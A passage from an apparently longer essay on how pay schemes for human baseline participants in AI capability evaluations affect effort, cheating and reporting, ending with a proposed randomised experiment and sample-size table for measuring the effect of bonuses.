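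**A completion bonus** matters most to people just below the target. If the target is a 60% win rate, a baseliner whose chatbot wins 57% of comparisons has a reason to work faster, stay to the end and take a risk. A baseliner at 61% has already earned the bonus, while one at 40% has no realistic chance of it and may as well leave. People can also reach the target by luck. If each test uses 200 comparisons, a chatbot with a true win rate of 57% will score 60% or more about one time in five. Someone who can submit it five times has a two-in-three chance of the bonus without improving anything. People who doubt they can reach 60% will see this as an offer of $640 and may turn it down.

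**A score-linked bonus** rewards every improvement above 50%, so people have a reason to keep working whether they are ahead or behind. It also gives them a reason to choose between tuning and the new method based on which is likely to raise the score more, as evaluators want. But the incentive is weak, because an hour that adds one point earns $16 on top of $80 in wages. The temptation to exploit a flaw in the scoring is also small, though it never goes away. The guaranteed $640 keeps the offer acceptable to cautious people, and the bonus attracts those who expect to do well.

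A prize encourages the most risk-taking. A baseliner five points behind gains nothing from tuning and has reason to gamble on the new method. One who is clearly ahead can relax, and one who is clearly behind would earn more by leaving for a job at $100 an hour. The temptation to cheat is also strongest under a prize, because $640 depends on a single ranking. Three of the four baseliners will earn less than they would on flat pay, so the prize may put off good researchers who dislike competing.

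**Pay for using the full time** mainly prevents quitting. Someone who leaves after seven hours gives up $240, the last hour's wage plus the bonus. The bonus does not reward working harder or taking risks, and a bored baseliner can collect it by starting a long training run and waiting. This scheme suits people with a whole day free.

For a fixed-time score, evaluators could combine two of these designs. Paying $70 an hour, $80 for staying to the end and $16 for each point above 50% would cost about the same as the others. Fewer attempts would fail RE-Bench's seven-to-nine-hour rule, and the pay would still reward good work.

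Any score bonus should depend on a hidden test. Jaffe and Sherburn show researchers their score on one set of data but withhold the score that counts, which comes from another set. An AI auditor also checks every submission for rule-breaking, and a person confirms each case. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data reserved for checking results. The auditor found no violations in the experts' best attempts, but those experts had no score bonus and so had less reason to cheat.

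A time-to-target task needs different pay terms. Evaluators could pay the full $640 to anyone who reaches the target, however quickly, and pay everyone else for the hours they worked. A baseliner who succeeds in five hours would then earn $128 an hour, and would earn no more in total by taking eight. To discourage guessing, evaluators could allow only one submission. A bonus for people who work all eight hours without reaching the target would also help, because evaluators would then know that each of them needed more than eight hours.

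### What evaluators should report

McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard under which a report with a human baseline must at least state how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how evaluators motivated participants, how long they actually spent on a typical question, and any signs of poor motivation. Other criteria cover the number of participants, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. The standard covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as AI self-improvement.

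The standard covers how a test is reported, not how good it is, so an evaluator who paid experts $5 each could get full credit for describing this honestly. McCaslin and colleagues do recommend strong incentives. Their model answer describes 15 experts paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours, with bonuses of $50, $100 or $200 for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. Unless the bonuses are cumulative, the most an expert can earn from them is one hour's pay. They also give someone at 75% who does not expect to reach 80% no reason to keep trying. Of the 15 experts, 14 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher, but self-ratings from paid participants are weak evidence of effort.

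McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues for more detailed guidance on human baselines. They cite it for the points that incentives can substantially affect performance, that small samples give noisy baselines, and that evaluators should calculate the sample size they need in advance.

Companies do not always report human results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. At least one report partly met each of 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest. On one of the six, however,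 the experts had taken a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer.

The template in *Incentive-Tuning* covers pay in more detail, with fields for the purpose of the pay scheme, the hourly rate and the reason for it, the largest possible bonus, the method of calculating the bonus, and the average and median amounts that people received. The review behind it found that only five of the 97 studies discussed how they explained incentives to participants. One study tested whether participants understood the reward rule before they began. Such a check could have helped METR's baseliners, since METR's notice leaves unclear which bonus people share when everyone fails.

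For human baselines on long research tasks, evaluators should also report how many people declined the offer, when and why each unsuccessful attempt ended, and whether other paid tasks were waiting. Readers could then judge whether people had a reason to dawdle or to leave early.

### An experiment to measure the effect of pay

Evaluators could measure how much pay matters by randomly assigning different bonuses to equally qualified people. Everyone would first do the same paid assessment and accept the same offer of $100 an hour plus a possible bonus. Evaluators would tell each person their bonus only after that, so that its size could not affect who took part. One group would get no bonus, and the other two would get $20 or $80 for each point they scored above 50%.

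Evaluators would measure active time from the screen recordings and record the score after each hour, when anyone quit, and the final score on a hidden test. They would also ban AI tools and check the recordings for secret use of them.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *δ* is the smallest effect worth detecting. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *δ*.

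If a crude first attempt at the chatbot wins 30% of comparisons and the average baseliner reaches 60%, the gain is 30 points, and a bonus that adds 4.5 points increases it by 15%. The TasteVal experts would have needed an improvement of about that size to match Opus 5.5's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn give no standard deviation for their experts' scores, so the table covers several possible values.

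| Standard deviation | People per group to detect 3 points | People per group to detect 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 63 | 28 |
| 9 points | 142 | 63 |
| 12 points | 251 | 112 |

Assuming a standard deviation of 9 points, the experiment would have three groups of 63 people, or 189 in total. Evaluators could assign nine people from each group to each of RE-Bench's seven tasks and rescale the scores to make them comparable. Wages, bonuses and GPU time would cost about $220,000, almost the same as TasteVal's 24 human runs. If average scores were the same with and without the bonus, the experiment would rule out a gain of more than about 3 points.

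Each person could instead do one task with a bonus and another without. If people's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, then 32 people doing two tasks each would compare two bonus levels as precisely as 126 people doing one task each. But someone who has just lost a bonus may try less hard than someone who never had one, so evaluators would have to vary whether the bonus task comes first or second.

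Evaluators should use people's scores, not just whether they pass. METR points out that evaluators can detect differences with fewer observations when they use continuous scores. If the pass mark is the average score without a bonus, an experiment that counts only passes would need about 100 people per group to detect the same 4.5-point gain, compared with 63 when using scores.

Dawdling would be much harder to measure on HCAST. Given METR's estimate of how widely individual times vary, detecting a 25% difference in speed would take about 230 successful attempts in each of two groups, or over 460 in total. METR's HCAST baseliners produced only 286, so a 25% slowdown could easily go unnoticed in METR's data, even if METR had paid half of its baseliners under different terms.

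Evaluators would need a separate experiment to measure the effect of pay on recruitment. They could advertise $75 an hour to some qualified people and $150 to others, chosen at random, and record who accepts. They could then raise everyone's pay to $150 before the work begins, to separate selection from effort as Herbst did with the data-entry workers.
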